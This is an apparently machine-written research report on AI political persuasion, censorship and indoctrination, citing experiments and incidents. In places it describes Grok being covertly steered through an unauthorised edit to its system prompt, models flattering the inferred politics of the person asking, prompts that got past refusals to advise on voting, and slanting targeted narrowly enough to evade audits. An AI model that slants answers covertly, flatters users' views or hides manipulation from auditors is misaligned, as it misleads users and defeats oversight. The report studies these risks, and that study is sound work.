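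The experiments on writing assistants and summaries suggest that such a slant could move opinions by around 0.2 standard deviations at first. They don't show whether the effect would add up over months of daily use, wear off between briefings, or shrink as users learned to distrust the agent. To find out, researchers could give a random half of an agent's users a slanted daily briefing for six months, with their consent, and survey everyone again a month after it stopped.

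## Is an AI more persuasive when it knows its user or is trusted?

Surveillance and dependency would add to a company's power over opinion if chatbots are more persuasive when they know a user well or the user trusts them. In experiments, giving a chatbot a few facts about someone has added little or nothing to its persuasiveness. Researchers have hardly tested the effect of trust that might build up over years, or of the amount of personal data that an AI agent could collect.

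### How an AI tailors an argument

A chatbot told to argue for rent control might tell a nurse that hospitals lose staff who can't afford to live nearby, and a retired man that his grandchildren could stay in the neighbourhood. The simplest way to tailor arguments like this is to put facts about the user into the system prompt, taken from a questionnaire, summaries of earlier chats, or another model's guesses. Developers can also train the model on conversations with people whose characteristics they know, or have a second model pick the draft reply most likely to convince that user. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tried all three methods in Britain, and none added more than one point to an average effect of about nine points.

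Tailoring helps only if different arguments work best on different people. Suppose one advert moves young voters by 6 points and old voters by 2, and another does the reverse. If half the voters are young, showing everyone the same advert moves opinion by 4 points on average, while matching adverts to age moves it by 6. But if the same advert works best on both groups, a campaign gains nothing from knowing voters' ages.

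### Cambridge Analytica and microtargeting

Political consultants were selling tailored persuasion before chatbots existed. Cambridge Analytica, which worked on Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, used data from tens of millions of Facebook users. Its chief executive, Alexander Nix, claimed it had inferred people's personalities from their online behaviour and changed their votes by exploiting their psychological weaknesses. The company closed in 2018 after several countries opened investigations.

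Its effect on votes is hard to establish. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, describe its claims as "most likely exaggerated". Using knowledge of people's personalities to persuade them is harder than inferring those personalities. The paper accepts that software can do the latter, and cites a study in which a program with access to 300 Facebook likes judged people's personalities more accurately than their spouses did.

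Simchon and colleagues showed people political adverts and measured their openness to experience, roughly a taste for novelty. People rated an advert as more persuasive when its wording suited their score. The effect for adverts rewritten by ChatGPT was less than half the effect for real Facebook adverts, and the effect for adverts rewritten by the older GPT-3 could have been due to chance. The researchers estimate that moving from a typical mismatch to a perfect match would lead about 2.5% more people to rate an advert above the midpoint of the persuasiveness scale. They describe these people as persuaded, although someone can rate an advert as persuasive without changing their mind.

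Ben Tappin and colleagues measured opinions directly in a 2023 paper that MIT News' *Study* describes. They first tested video adverts about an immigration bill and universal basic income on more than 23,000 people, and used the results to predict which advert would work best on whom. Then they showed more than 5,000 people a targeted advert, the best advert overall, or one picked at random. Targeting by a single trait, such as party, could be 70% more effective than showing everyone the best advert. Using up to four traits brought no further gain. The benefit of targeting also depended on the issue. According to Velez and colleagues, even random adverts changed opinions on basic income, while on immigration only targeted adverts clearly did.

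Tailoring messages to readers did not make them more persuasive when GPT-4 had to guess what would appeal to each person. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts had GPT-4 write 200-word messages on four issues for Americans, using up to nine facts about each reader. The best general message moved opinions by 6.2 percentage points and the tailored ones by 4.8, a difference small enough to be due to chance. On two of the issues, NATO and sanctions on China, the tailored messages did clearly worse. Messages based on nine facts did no better than those based on one.

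The two experiments may have produced conflicting results because they used different information to tailor their messages. Tappin and colleagues knew how thousands of similar people had responded to each advert. GPT-4's messages were based only on generalisations about groups such as religious Democrats, and Hackenburg and Margetts suspect this may have produced stereotyped messages that put people off.

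### The debates with GPT-4

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, seemed to find a much larger benefit. They had 900 people argue an assigned side of an issue for about ten minutes, against either a person or GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation.

With those facts, GPT-4 had 81% higher odds of increasing participants' agreement with its side than a human debater without them. This means that when the two were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64% of the time. Human debaters given the same facts were not clearly more persuasive than those without them.

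The 81% compares an AI with a human, so it combines the benefit of being GPT-4 with the benefit of having the facts. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the facts isolates the effect of personal data. The original paper reported the difference between those two as statistically significant, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues' *Author Correction* (2026) says this was a calculation error. The facts raised the odds by 49%, with a margin of error from −3% to 128%. By the same conversion as before, GPT-4 with the facts would be more persuasive than GPT-4 without them about 60% of the time, but the true figure could be from 49% to 69%.

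Personal data may well have helped, but the experiment was too small to show this. Even after the correction, *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (October 2026) mistakenly cited the 81% as the advantage over a persuader without personal data, and treated the importance of personalisation as settled.

### Would years of conversation make a difference?

An AI agent could know much more about a person than six demographic facts. Those facts describe groups, while an agent with access to a woman's mail might know that her mother waited nine hours in an emergency room last winter. Hackenburg and Margetts say their result may be a lower bound, and in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024) they agree with two critics that the result does not rule out effective personalisation by AI.

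More data about the user may not help much either. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues gave some of their chatbots the participant's own explanation of her view, which is arguably more useful for changing her mind than her shopping history, and the gain was still under a point. People also reveal a good deal as they talk, so a chatbot that starts with no information can adapt during the conversation. A chatbot that misjudges its user could even be less persuasive than one that makes no guess. In the donation experiments of *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), personalised appeals raised more money than general ones in one study but not in the other, while appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worst in both.

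Data about users might be more valuable for learning what works than for tailoring messages. David Rand, who worked with Tappin, told MIT News that a company selling products can see who buys and adjust its adverts, whereas campaigns rarely find out how anyone voted. An agent that reads its user's mail might see whether she donated to a candidate or asked for a postal ballot. Data could also help a controller choose whom to approach. The petition experiments suggest that people who already agree are the easiest to move to action, and an agent could identify them. Experiments that compare tailored with general messages do not measure either advantage.

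An AI agent could also respond to a user's physical signals. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 24 people in virtual-reality headsets discuss everyday opinions with a GPT-4 chatbot. In half the conversations, the chatbot received readings of the participants' heart rate and pupil size, which they did not know at first. Participants moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with the readings and 12 of 46 without. The average difference was 0.57 points on a seven-point scale, with an uncertainty range of 0.06 to 1.07.

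The experiment had so few participants that the size of the effect is very uncertain. The chatbots with readings also had extra instructions to judge the person's state and choose a suitable tone. Those instructions might have made the chatbots more persuasive even if the readings were meaningless, and the experiment didn't include a version with fake readings to test this.

### Does trust make people easier to persuade?

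The companion app's influence on the divorced man depends on his trust in it as well as on its data about him. None of the experiments described here built up trust in one group but not another and then tried to change both groups' political views.

Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, tested only whether personal data builds a bond between user and AI. For five days, 992 people spent 15 to 20 minutes a day getting relationship advice from an AI. One version remembered earlier conversations, another had a profile drawn from a long questionnaire, and a third had neither. Participants noticed the personalisation, but it did not make them feel closer to the AI or find it more useful. Ratings of closeness and usefulness rose over the five days in all three groups, so repeated use seems to have mattered more than personalisation.

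Memory may have affected both how much people disclosed and how readily they accepted the AI's suggestions. Among people whose AI remembered them, the rate of revealing personal information grew about 60% faster from day to day than in the group without personalisation, although they did not report sharing more. In a final task, they also accepted slightly more of the AI's plausible suggestions, but no more of its impossible ones. The researchers had not planned either comparison and did not correct for making multiple comparisons, so both results could be due to chance. The study also lasted only five days, and Akbulut and colleagues point out that access to email or browsing history might have different effects.

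There is only weak evidence that trust makes a chatbot more persuasive. In the eight-week experiment, the covert chatbot moved people who had trusted it beforehand by 0.060 standard deviations and everyone else by 0.021. This gap fits Amodei's argument, but one at least as large would appear by chance 38% of the time if trust made no difference. Velez and colleagues also did not assign trust at random, so even a real gap might exist because trusting people are easier to persuade in general. Among people who had trusted the chatbot, the effect was still only a sixth of that of one open conversation.

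*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) has a similar limitation. In the study, 407 people got advice from an assistant that argued against expert recommendations in a fictional situation. Those who trusted the assistant more were more persuaded, but they may have trusted it because it had convinced them. Making the assistant warmer or fitting its advice to the person's situation did not increase persuasion through trust, and the plain, neutral version persuaded people most. Experience with chatbots does not seem to make people more persuadable either. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found that political conversations had similar effects on people who were familiar with language models and people who were not.

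### When people suspect a slant

There is better evidence that suspicion reduces persuasion. In the experiment by DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT about an economic belief that most economists reject, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT had instructions to change their minds while staying truthful. Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT had learned from sources favouring the party they opposed, and saw a photograph of Sam Altman with one of that party's politicians.

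According to *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, a message suggesting that the chatbot was politically biased cut the average change in belief by 28%. Among people who did not see the message, 34% fully reversed their view, compared with 22% of those who did. The message made people write more and argue back rather than lose interest. It reduced persuasion about equally among people with high and low trust in AI, so suspicion of a particular chatbot may matter more than their general attitude to AI.

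The chatbot in that experiment was correcting mistakes, so telling people that ChatGPT was biased against them made them less receptive to accurate information. The message had this effect on both Democrats and Republicans. A politician could use the same tactic against any assistant that contradicted him.

A general warning can make AI less persuasive without accusing anyone. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, Orchinik and Rand told some participants that developers can prompt language models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may present one side of an issue selectively. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* reports that these warnings cut the change in people's views by 48%, with a margin of error from 37% to 60%. Telling people which side the chatbot would take made no clear difference. People's overall trust in AI did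 not fall noticeably, so they could presumably keep using it for other things.

Participants read these warnings just before a conversation in which the chatbot openly argued with them. Someone who clicked through the same notice when installing an assistant two years ago may get no protection from it. Warnings can also fail in the short term. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) reports three studies in which pop-ups did not remove the advantage of adverts matched to people's personalities. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues report that labelling a message as AI-generated did not make it less persuasive either.

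### Which parts of the feedback loop have support?

Experiments have tested some steps in the proposed loop between reliance, data and influence, mostly over short periods:

| Step | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| People who use an assistant share more with it | Some support: disclosures rose over five days, and perhaps faster when the AI remembered earlier chats |
| Personal data makes it harder to leave | No sign over five days that it increases closeness or usefulness; switching itself is untested |
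| Personal data makes it more persuasive | Small or no gains from questionnaires and demographic facts; years of mail and chats are untested |
| Trust makes it more persuasive | Suspicion reduces persuasion; trust built up through long use is untested |
| The company's influence makes people more reliant | Untested |

The third step, which would make surveillance a cause of indoctrination, is the weakest of the steps that researchers have tested repeatedly. In the British experiments, personal data accounted for about a twentieth of the chatbots' effect. If that holds for agents, a law that stopped companies from using personal data in political messages would protect people's privacy but leave most of the agents' persuasive power in place. A company, or a government that controlled it, could make the same argument to every user without knowing anything about them.

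## Who decides what an AI says about politics, and has that power been used?

Governments, AI companies, people with access to a chatbot's instructions and outsiders who publish web pages have all affected what chatbots say about politics. The clearest deliberate case is China, where the law requires AI companies to restrict political content. Much of the slant researchers have measured elsewhere seems unplanned, although someone at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, deliberately steered its chatbot Grok in May 2025.

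### The text a model learns from

Language models learn from web pages, and a government that controls the press decides what many of those pages contain. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched the Chinese part of a public training dataset for passages from news that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, which is 1.64% of the total but about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer couldn't remove most of this text by blocking those sites.

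The researchers then gave Llama 2, a small downloadable model, extra training on scripted news. After 6,400 articles, almost 80% of its answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's. When the researchers asked whether China was an autocracy, the original answered yes. A version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China was a democracy. Commercial developers mix such articles with far more text from elsewhere, so the effect on their models could be much smaller.

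Waight and colleagues could not retrain commercial models, so they asked them the same questions in Chinese and English. Human judges found GPT-3.5's Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 75% of the time. On questions that weren't about China, they chose the Chinese answer about half the time. Across 37 countries with a language spoken mainly there, models' answers in the local language tended to be more favourable to the government where the press was less free. People who write in their country's language may be more patriotic than foreigners, so this comparison cannot prove that state media are responsible. Solomon Messing, one of the researchers, repeated the tests on current models and found the same pattern, reporting on his website, solomonmg, a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and pro-government answers.

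Waight and colleagues think this influence has so far been unintentional, since governments wrote the propaganda for human readers. They worry that governments will now write it for AI too. Smaller languages are the most exposed. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that state media supplied up to 17.8% of web text in Uyghur. Developers can filter propaganda out of their data, but they then have to decide what counts as propaganda. The makers of a model for European languages filtered out Russian state propaganda, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026).

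### Post-training and filters

Post-training lets a company choose which political questions its model answers. According to research cited in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 avoids sensitive subjects in several languages, and other models trained on its answers also avoid them. This suggests the restrictions are partly in the model and not only in a filter on DeepSeek's website.

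More post-training can remove a model's political restrictions. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 on about 40,000 prompts covering some 300 subjects censored in China, and released a version that discussed those subjects. Anyone with a copy of a model and a modest budget could use the same method to add restrictions.

A company can also put a filter around a model without changing it. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) reports that Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, refused 20 questions about company accounts on its maker's own service but answered all 20 on another company's. Eight of the refusals concerned a liquor company whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. Six concerned the games company Nintendo, whose report contained nothing politically sensitive.

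### The system prompt

Grok is the best-known case of steering a chatbot through its system prompt. On May 14, 2025, it started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations on X. According to an xAI statement quoted in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), someone had changed Grok's prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 that morning to make it give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI also said the change had bypassed its review process.

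xAI did not name the person responsible. Musk had himself accused South African leaders of promoting the genocide of white people, as SpaceDaily notes, but that does not show that he ordered the change. The company promised round-the-clock monitoring and began publishing Grok's system prompts.

In February 2025 Grok's prompt had also contained an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, which xAI again blamed on an unauthorised change, according to The Decoder (2025). In July xAI added an instruction not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims, and Grok was soon praising Hitler. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that xAI then removed the instruction.

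Editing the prompt was a clumsy way to steer Grok. Users noticed the May change within hours because South Africa came up in answers to questions about baseball. An instruction to slant only answers about South Africa would have been much harder to spot.

### The websites a chatbot searches

Many chatbots search the web before answering, so the sources they choose can affect what they say about politics. Convovo, a research studio led by Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 races in the 2026 US midterms, and told them to name one candidate. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) reports that Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92% of its answers and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97%. Grok's search results included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of answers and the site of Turning Point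 Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23%.

Web sources seem to explain much of Grok's behaviour. Without web access, it declined to choose in 27 of 30 cases, according to Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026). Begeek adds that some requests to Grok contained extra instructions that the researchers hadn't written and couldn't see. These could be routine or could have affected the result.

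OpenAI objected that Convovo had used a developer interface, and that ChatGPT itself refuses to tell people how to vote. Parikh replied that simple prompts got past the refusals in both companies' apps and produced largely the same choices, according to Сизов's *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* (2026). Few voters would try such prompts, but Parikh is more broadly concerned that the same leanings could affect answers to less direct questions, such as which issues matter most in an election.

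Outsiders have tried to plant material for chatbots to find. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites with few human readers, published millions of articles in 2024. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in a third of its tests. Maxim Alyukov and colleagues later tested four chatbots and found a much lower rate. They reported in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* that 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% mentioned Pravda sites, mostly on subjects that better sources had not covered. If that pattern holds, planted articles are more dangerous in an obscure local race than in a presidential one.

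Governments can also pay for this work openly. In September 2025 an American firm run by Brad Parscale, a former Trump campaign manager, registered as an agent working for Israel. Its filing listed websites and other content meant to influence how GPT models frame their answers. The filing shows what the firm intended, but not whether any answers changed.

### China's rules and their effects

Under China's 2023 rules, generative AI services must uphold "core socialist values" and must not produce content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image. Services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register before release. By November 2025, 611 had registered, according to CEIAS, a Central European research institute.

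Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models for *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026). When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan's model refused 60% of the questions, DeepSeek 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The five American models refused between 0% and 3%. Some answers were worse than a refusal because they were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist.

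Pan and Xu say their comparison cannot prove that the rules caused the difference. But Chinese models refused much less often on milder topics, so technical weakness is an unlikely explanation. ChatGLM, which refused least, was the only one of the four released before the rules took effect.

In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a more precise test. They asked models for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, changing only the names of the cities and the government. Kimi, for instance, offered a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city but declined to help with the same petition in China.

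| Where the activity takes place | Refusals by four Chinese models | Refusals by four American models |
|---|---|---|
| China | 86% | 23% |
| A foreign democracy | 24% | 0% |
| An invented place | 29% | 0.3% |

The Chinese models refused requests for help with organising people more often than requests for help with expressing an opinion, even when the requests supported the government. They refused 54% of requests to organise pro-government activity and 24% of requests to express a pro-government view. Earlier research on Chinese social media similarly found that censors there worry more about collective action than about criticism. But the models were less selective than those censors, because they also refused 42% of requests to criticise a government without organising anyone.

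Similar restrictions can reach people outside the countries that impose them. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, ran tests from Australia on ten commercial models, most of them American. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) reports that the models refused 34% of requests for critical flyers and poems about governments that restrict speech, compared with 14% of those about more permissive governments. Some models cited a policy against criticising named leaders when asked about Xi Jinping or the Saudi crown prince, then wrote the same kind of flyer about Donald Trump or King Charles.

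The Board could not determine the cause. The models might have learned caution from their training text, or developers might have wanted to protect users who could go to prison for a flyer. In either case, an exile in Sydney who wants to criticise her former government would get less help than an Australian who wants to criticise his own.

### Measuring political lean

It is hard to tell from a model's answers alone whether anyone meant to slant them. A written instruction, a legal requirement or a sudden change on one subject is good evidence of intent. A general lean to the left or right could come from the training text, the preferences of the people who rated answers during post-training, or a decision by management.

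In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024), Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages, then had each model rate how favourable its own description was, instead of asking it for opinions. American models working in English described Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists more favourably than Chinese models working in Chinese did, while the Chinese models described Soviet, North Korean and Chinese leaders more favourably. American models also differed from one another on progressive values.

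The paper's title claims more than this method can show. A model's ratings changed with the language of the question, and its creators presumably hadn't planned that. The results are consistent with models reflecting their creators' views, but also with models reflecting whatever people write in each language.

Most other studies give models political questionnaires, and usually find that they lean left. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, found the same lean in six models, then repeated the questions with an added sentence in which the person asking claimed to be a conservative Republican. On 500 divisive survey questions, the models were closer to Democrats' answers 70–77% of the time without that sentence and 14–43% of the time with it. The answers moved much less when the person claimed to be a progressive Democrat.

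The models' left-leaning answers may have been tailored to what a researcher would want to hear. When Törnberg and Schimmel asked which answer the person asking would prefer, the models chose the Democratic one 75% of the time even when that person had given no political identity. The models do lean left under those conditions, but a Republican might get different answers from an assistant that has been told his politics.

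Scores also depend on details that should not matter. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) varied the Political Compass, a popular online quiz, in 300 ways and found that instructions, language and answer format each strongly affected the models' scores. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) uses thousands of real motions from the Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish parliaments instead of a quiz, so that researchers don't choose the questions.

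AI companies run their own tests for political bias. In November 2025 Anthropic published one that used 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing sides, such as a request for an essay supporting a policy and another for an essay opposing it. A model scored well if it helped both sides equally. Anthropic's two models scored 94% and 95%, slightly below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 but above GPT-5 (89%) and Meta's Llama 4 (66%). A month earlier OpenAI had estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies showed any political bias.

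These figures don't contradict Convovo's results. Most ChatGPT replies have nothing to do with politics, and a model can write equally good essays for both parties while choosing the same party whenever someone makes it pick one. Both companies also designed their own tests and used their own models to grade the answers. Anthropic published its questions and method, so others can repeat the test with a different grader.

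### Do similar models make people think alike?

The evidence that AI makes people's writing more alike is stronger than the evidence that it makes their opinions more alike. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues cite an experiment by Vishakh Padmakumar and He He in which people wrote argumentative essays with or without AI. Essays became more similar when people used a model trained on human feedback, but not when they used an earlier version without that training. The similarity came mainly from the sentences the model supplied, while the parts people wrote themselves stayed about as varied as before.

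Slanted writing assistants can also shift their users' opinions, at least briefly, so views might converge if most people used the same assistant. But Grok and GPT named the same candidate in fewer than 10% of races, which suggests that the views of people who use different products could diverge. The models in Törnberg and Schimmel's study gave conservatives more conservative answers, which suggests that flattery could keep existing disagreements in place. To test this, researchers would need to follow the spread of opinion among users of one assistant for months, which none of these studies did.

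### Rules in the United States and Europe

Donald Trump signed an order in July 2025 on "woke AI" in the federal government. It requires the language models that agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A company can comply partly by disclosing its system prompt, specifications or test results. The order does not apply to what a company sells to the public.

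The European Union's AI Act bans AI that uses manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, but only if this impairs their ability to make an informed decision and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. It would be hard to prove that a slightly one-sided answer about a hospital meets that test. The Act also treats systems intended to influence votes as high-risk, which brings extra duties. A general assistant would probably fall outside that category unless someone could show that its maker intended it to affect elections.

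AI companies also set their own rules. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around five values, including honesty and human agency (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asks the model to be even-handed on contested political questions and generally to keep its opinions on them to itself. It also tells Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately.

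Because these documents are public, outsiders can judge the models against them. But each company can rewrite its own document, and Anthropic's covers only its general-access models, so a specialised model for a government could follow different rules.

### Is required neutrality a form of control?

A government that decides what counts as neutral gains influence over what AI says. Trump's order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma but gives no conservative example. Companies that want federal contracts might avoid anything the administration dislikes, even in their public products, because maintaining two versions costs money. Buyl and colleagues doubt that any model can be neutral and would rather see models with different viewpoints compete.

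Politicians may also apply such a standard selectively. *The Right's "Liberal Bias" Con Is Alive and Well* (Molloy, 2026) criticises Vice President JD Vance for warning that the people who build AI will push their politics into every answer, while possibly excusing Musk, whose company has been caught doing this.

Supporters can reply that a government has to set some standard for the software its own staff use. An official who asks for a summary of a tax bill should not get an argument for one party's position. The order also leaves companies free to sell other models to everyone else, whereas Chinese companies need approval before they can offer a service to the public. And an agency can run some tests of neutrality without deciding which party is right, such as checking whether a model helps both sides equally and whether its maker has disclosed its instructions.

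That reply works well for rules about disclosure and equal treatment, but less well for rules about content. Equal treatment is the wrong standard where one side has the facts wrong, for example about the date of an election, so someone still has to decide which questions are open. Abuse is less likely if courts or independent bodies make that decision than if the officials whom the AI might criticise make it.

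### What outside audits can catch

Outsiders can look for a slant by asking an AI the same questions repeatedly and watching for changes, since any slant has to appear in what the AI says or does. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) did this from July to September 2025 with questions based on Wikipedia articles, and found that DeepSeek repeatedly refused to answer those about freedom of speech in China.

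Auditors can still miss a slant if they test the wrong thing. Liu, Yu and colleagues found that Chinese models evaded the question in 23% of their political answers in Chinese, compared with 2% in English, so an audit that counted only outright refusals in English would have missed much of this evasion. Results can also depend on how auditors access the model. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) reports that Moonshot, which makes Kimi, blocked 55 of 200 requests critical of China before its model could answer them. Someone who downloaded the model would not have encountered that filter.

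Personalisation makes political slant much harder to detect. Suppose a company slants its answers for one user in 1,000, such as undecided voters in a few districts. An auditor with 500 randomly chosen test accounts would have only a 39% chance of including an affected account (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰), and would need about 3,000 accounts for a 95% chance. Even then, a single odd answer would prove little, because chatbots' answers vary. If the company used years of emails to choose its targets, new test accounts might never be chosen.

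Auditors could avoid some of these problems by asking real users to donate their conversations, or by using legal powers to inspect a company's instructions and logs. *« IA, dis-moi pour qui voter »* (Badouard, 2026) reports that French and European regulators are hiring data specialists to develop new audit methods. The first round of France's presidential election is due on April 18, 2027.

Outsiders can't send questions to a model that runs only inside a ministry, an army or a company. If such a model left certain objections out of every briefing, the staff who read the briefings would be best placed to notice, but they would have to know enough about the subject to recognize what was missing.

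## What did indoctrination take before AI, and does AI meet those conditions?

To indoctrinate people, whoever controls what an AI says about politics has to get them to believe it for years, even after they hear good reasons not to. The persuasion experiments don't test this, because their participants hear one side only briefly and then go back to hearing other opinions. A school can teach the same doctrine every week for years, with a teacher's authority, and examine students on it. Better evidence on indoctrination comes from textbooks, censorship and propaganda that governments introduced before chatbots existed.

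### A new politics textbook in China

Between 2004 and 2010, almost every Chinese province introduced new politics textbooks for senior high schools, partly to give students more favourable views of the country's institutions. Only students starting high school got the new books, so people one year apart in the same province studied different material. *Curriculum and ideology* (Cantoni, Chen and colleagues, 2017) used this as a natural experiment, surveying nearly 2,000 students at Peking University to check whether attitudes jumped between year groups when a province switched.

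Students who had used the new books trusted officials more, thought bribery was less common, saw China as more democratic and were more sceptical of free markets. Most of these shifts were between 0.1 and 0.2 standard deviations (SD). One openly persuasive conversation about basic income had a larger effect (0.36 SD), but the researchers measured it straight afterwards, while some of the Chinese students had been out of school for almost three years when their views were measured. The Chinese study compares two textbooks that the same ruling party approved, so it probably understates the total effect of political schooling.

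On the median question, the new textbooks persuaded about 8% of the students who would not otherwise have held the intended view. They had no clear effect on national identity or on political activity such as voting. Support for environmental protection, which the books were meant to raise, fell if anything. Cantoni and colleagues conclude that an authoritarian state can "effectively indoctrinate students". But they did not test whether the students would change their minds again if they saw contrary evidence, so ordinary teaching could explain the shifts.

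### When students can read censored news

Two of the same economists, Yuyu Chen and David Yang, later ran a field experiment close to that test. For *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), they recruited 1,800 university students in Beijing and gave a random group free tools for bypassing China's internet censorship for 18 months. Nearly half of this group never used the tools, and almost none of those who did spent time on blocked foreign news sites.

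Some students also received small rewards for visiting those sites over four months. They kept reading after the rewards stopped, and about 23% of those who were new to uncensored internet later paid to keep their access. Despite years of official teaching, they became more pessimistic about China's economy and more critical of its government. Chen and Yang found that the median student moved from the 47th percentile to the 55th on a scale combining knowledge, beliefs and attitudes. If scores follow a bell curve, that is about 0.2 SD, roughly as large as the textbook effect but in the opposite direction.

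The students were no more willing to protest, but they were 64% more likely to consider studying abroad, according to SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary from Stanford University. They passed on little of what they learned. When one student knew about a censored event from foreign news, her roommate was only 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly.

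Censorship can work even when it is easy to get around. Tools for bypassing China's censorship cost at most $25 a month, yet only about 3% of Chinese internet users regularly bought them. "We need to tell people where to look," Yang told the American Economic Association. The same problem weakens the argument that competition between AI assistants protects people from indoctrination, because a rival assistant helps only people who think to ask it.

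### Beliefs that lasted half a century

Nazi Germany provides stronger evidence of indoctrination. In *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, Voigtländer and Voth (2015) analysed surveys from 1996 and 2006 of 5,300 people in 264 towns and cities. They counted respondents as committed antisemites if they gave one of the two most hostile answers on a seven-point scale to each of three questions, such as whether Jews have too much influence in the world.

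About 3.6% of people born outside the 1930s met that definition. Among people born in the 1930s, who were between 6 and 15 when the war ended, the share was 5.8 percentage points higher after adjusting for education and other characteristics. They had lived for more than 50 years under governments that rejected Nazi racial teaching. A belief held this long despite contrary evidence fits the definition of indoctrination much better than anything found in the Chinese studies. Still, about nine in ten of this generation did not meet the researchers' definition.

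Comparing generations is less reliable than comparing neighbouring school years. People born in the 1930s also lived through bombing and defeat, and many lost their fathers, all of which could have affected their views. When Voigtländer and Voth looked only at people born before 1950, the gap shrank to 3.9 points.

The researchers think schools and the Hitler Youth did most of the indoctrinating. The rise in antisemitism was no larger in places with more radios, cinema seats or Nazi party members per person. Schools and the Hitler Youth reached children everywhere, so the researchers had no unexposed group to compare and had to infer their effect by ruling out other explanations.

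Older prejudice made the teaching more effective but was not essential. Openly antisemitic parties had stood for election in some places between 1890 and 1912. Where their average vote had been 10 percentage points higher, the share of committed antisemites was about 4 points higher among people born in the 1930s, but only about half a point higher among everyone else. Where these parties had won no votes or had not stood, people born in the 1930s were still about 4 points more likely than others to be committed antisemites.

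### Propaganda that backfired

Nazi radio worked less well on unsympathetic audiences. In *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues report that antisemitic broadcasts encouraged ordinary Germans to attack Jews and denounce them to the authorities. The broadcasts were most effective where antisemitism had historically been high, and had the opposite effect where it had been low. Many listeners were adults who already had opinions, whereas young schoolchildren had few of their own to set against their teacher's.

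Schools can fail too, especially when families teach something different. After the First World War, Ohio and Indiana banned German from elementary schools to make German immigrants' children more American. Vasiliki Fouka, whose research Cantoni and colleagues mention, found that the affected children were later more likely to marry other German-Americans and give their own children German names, and less likely to volunteer in the Second World War.

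### Belief and public conformity

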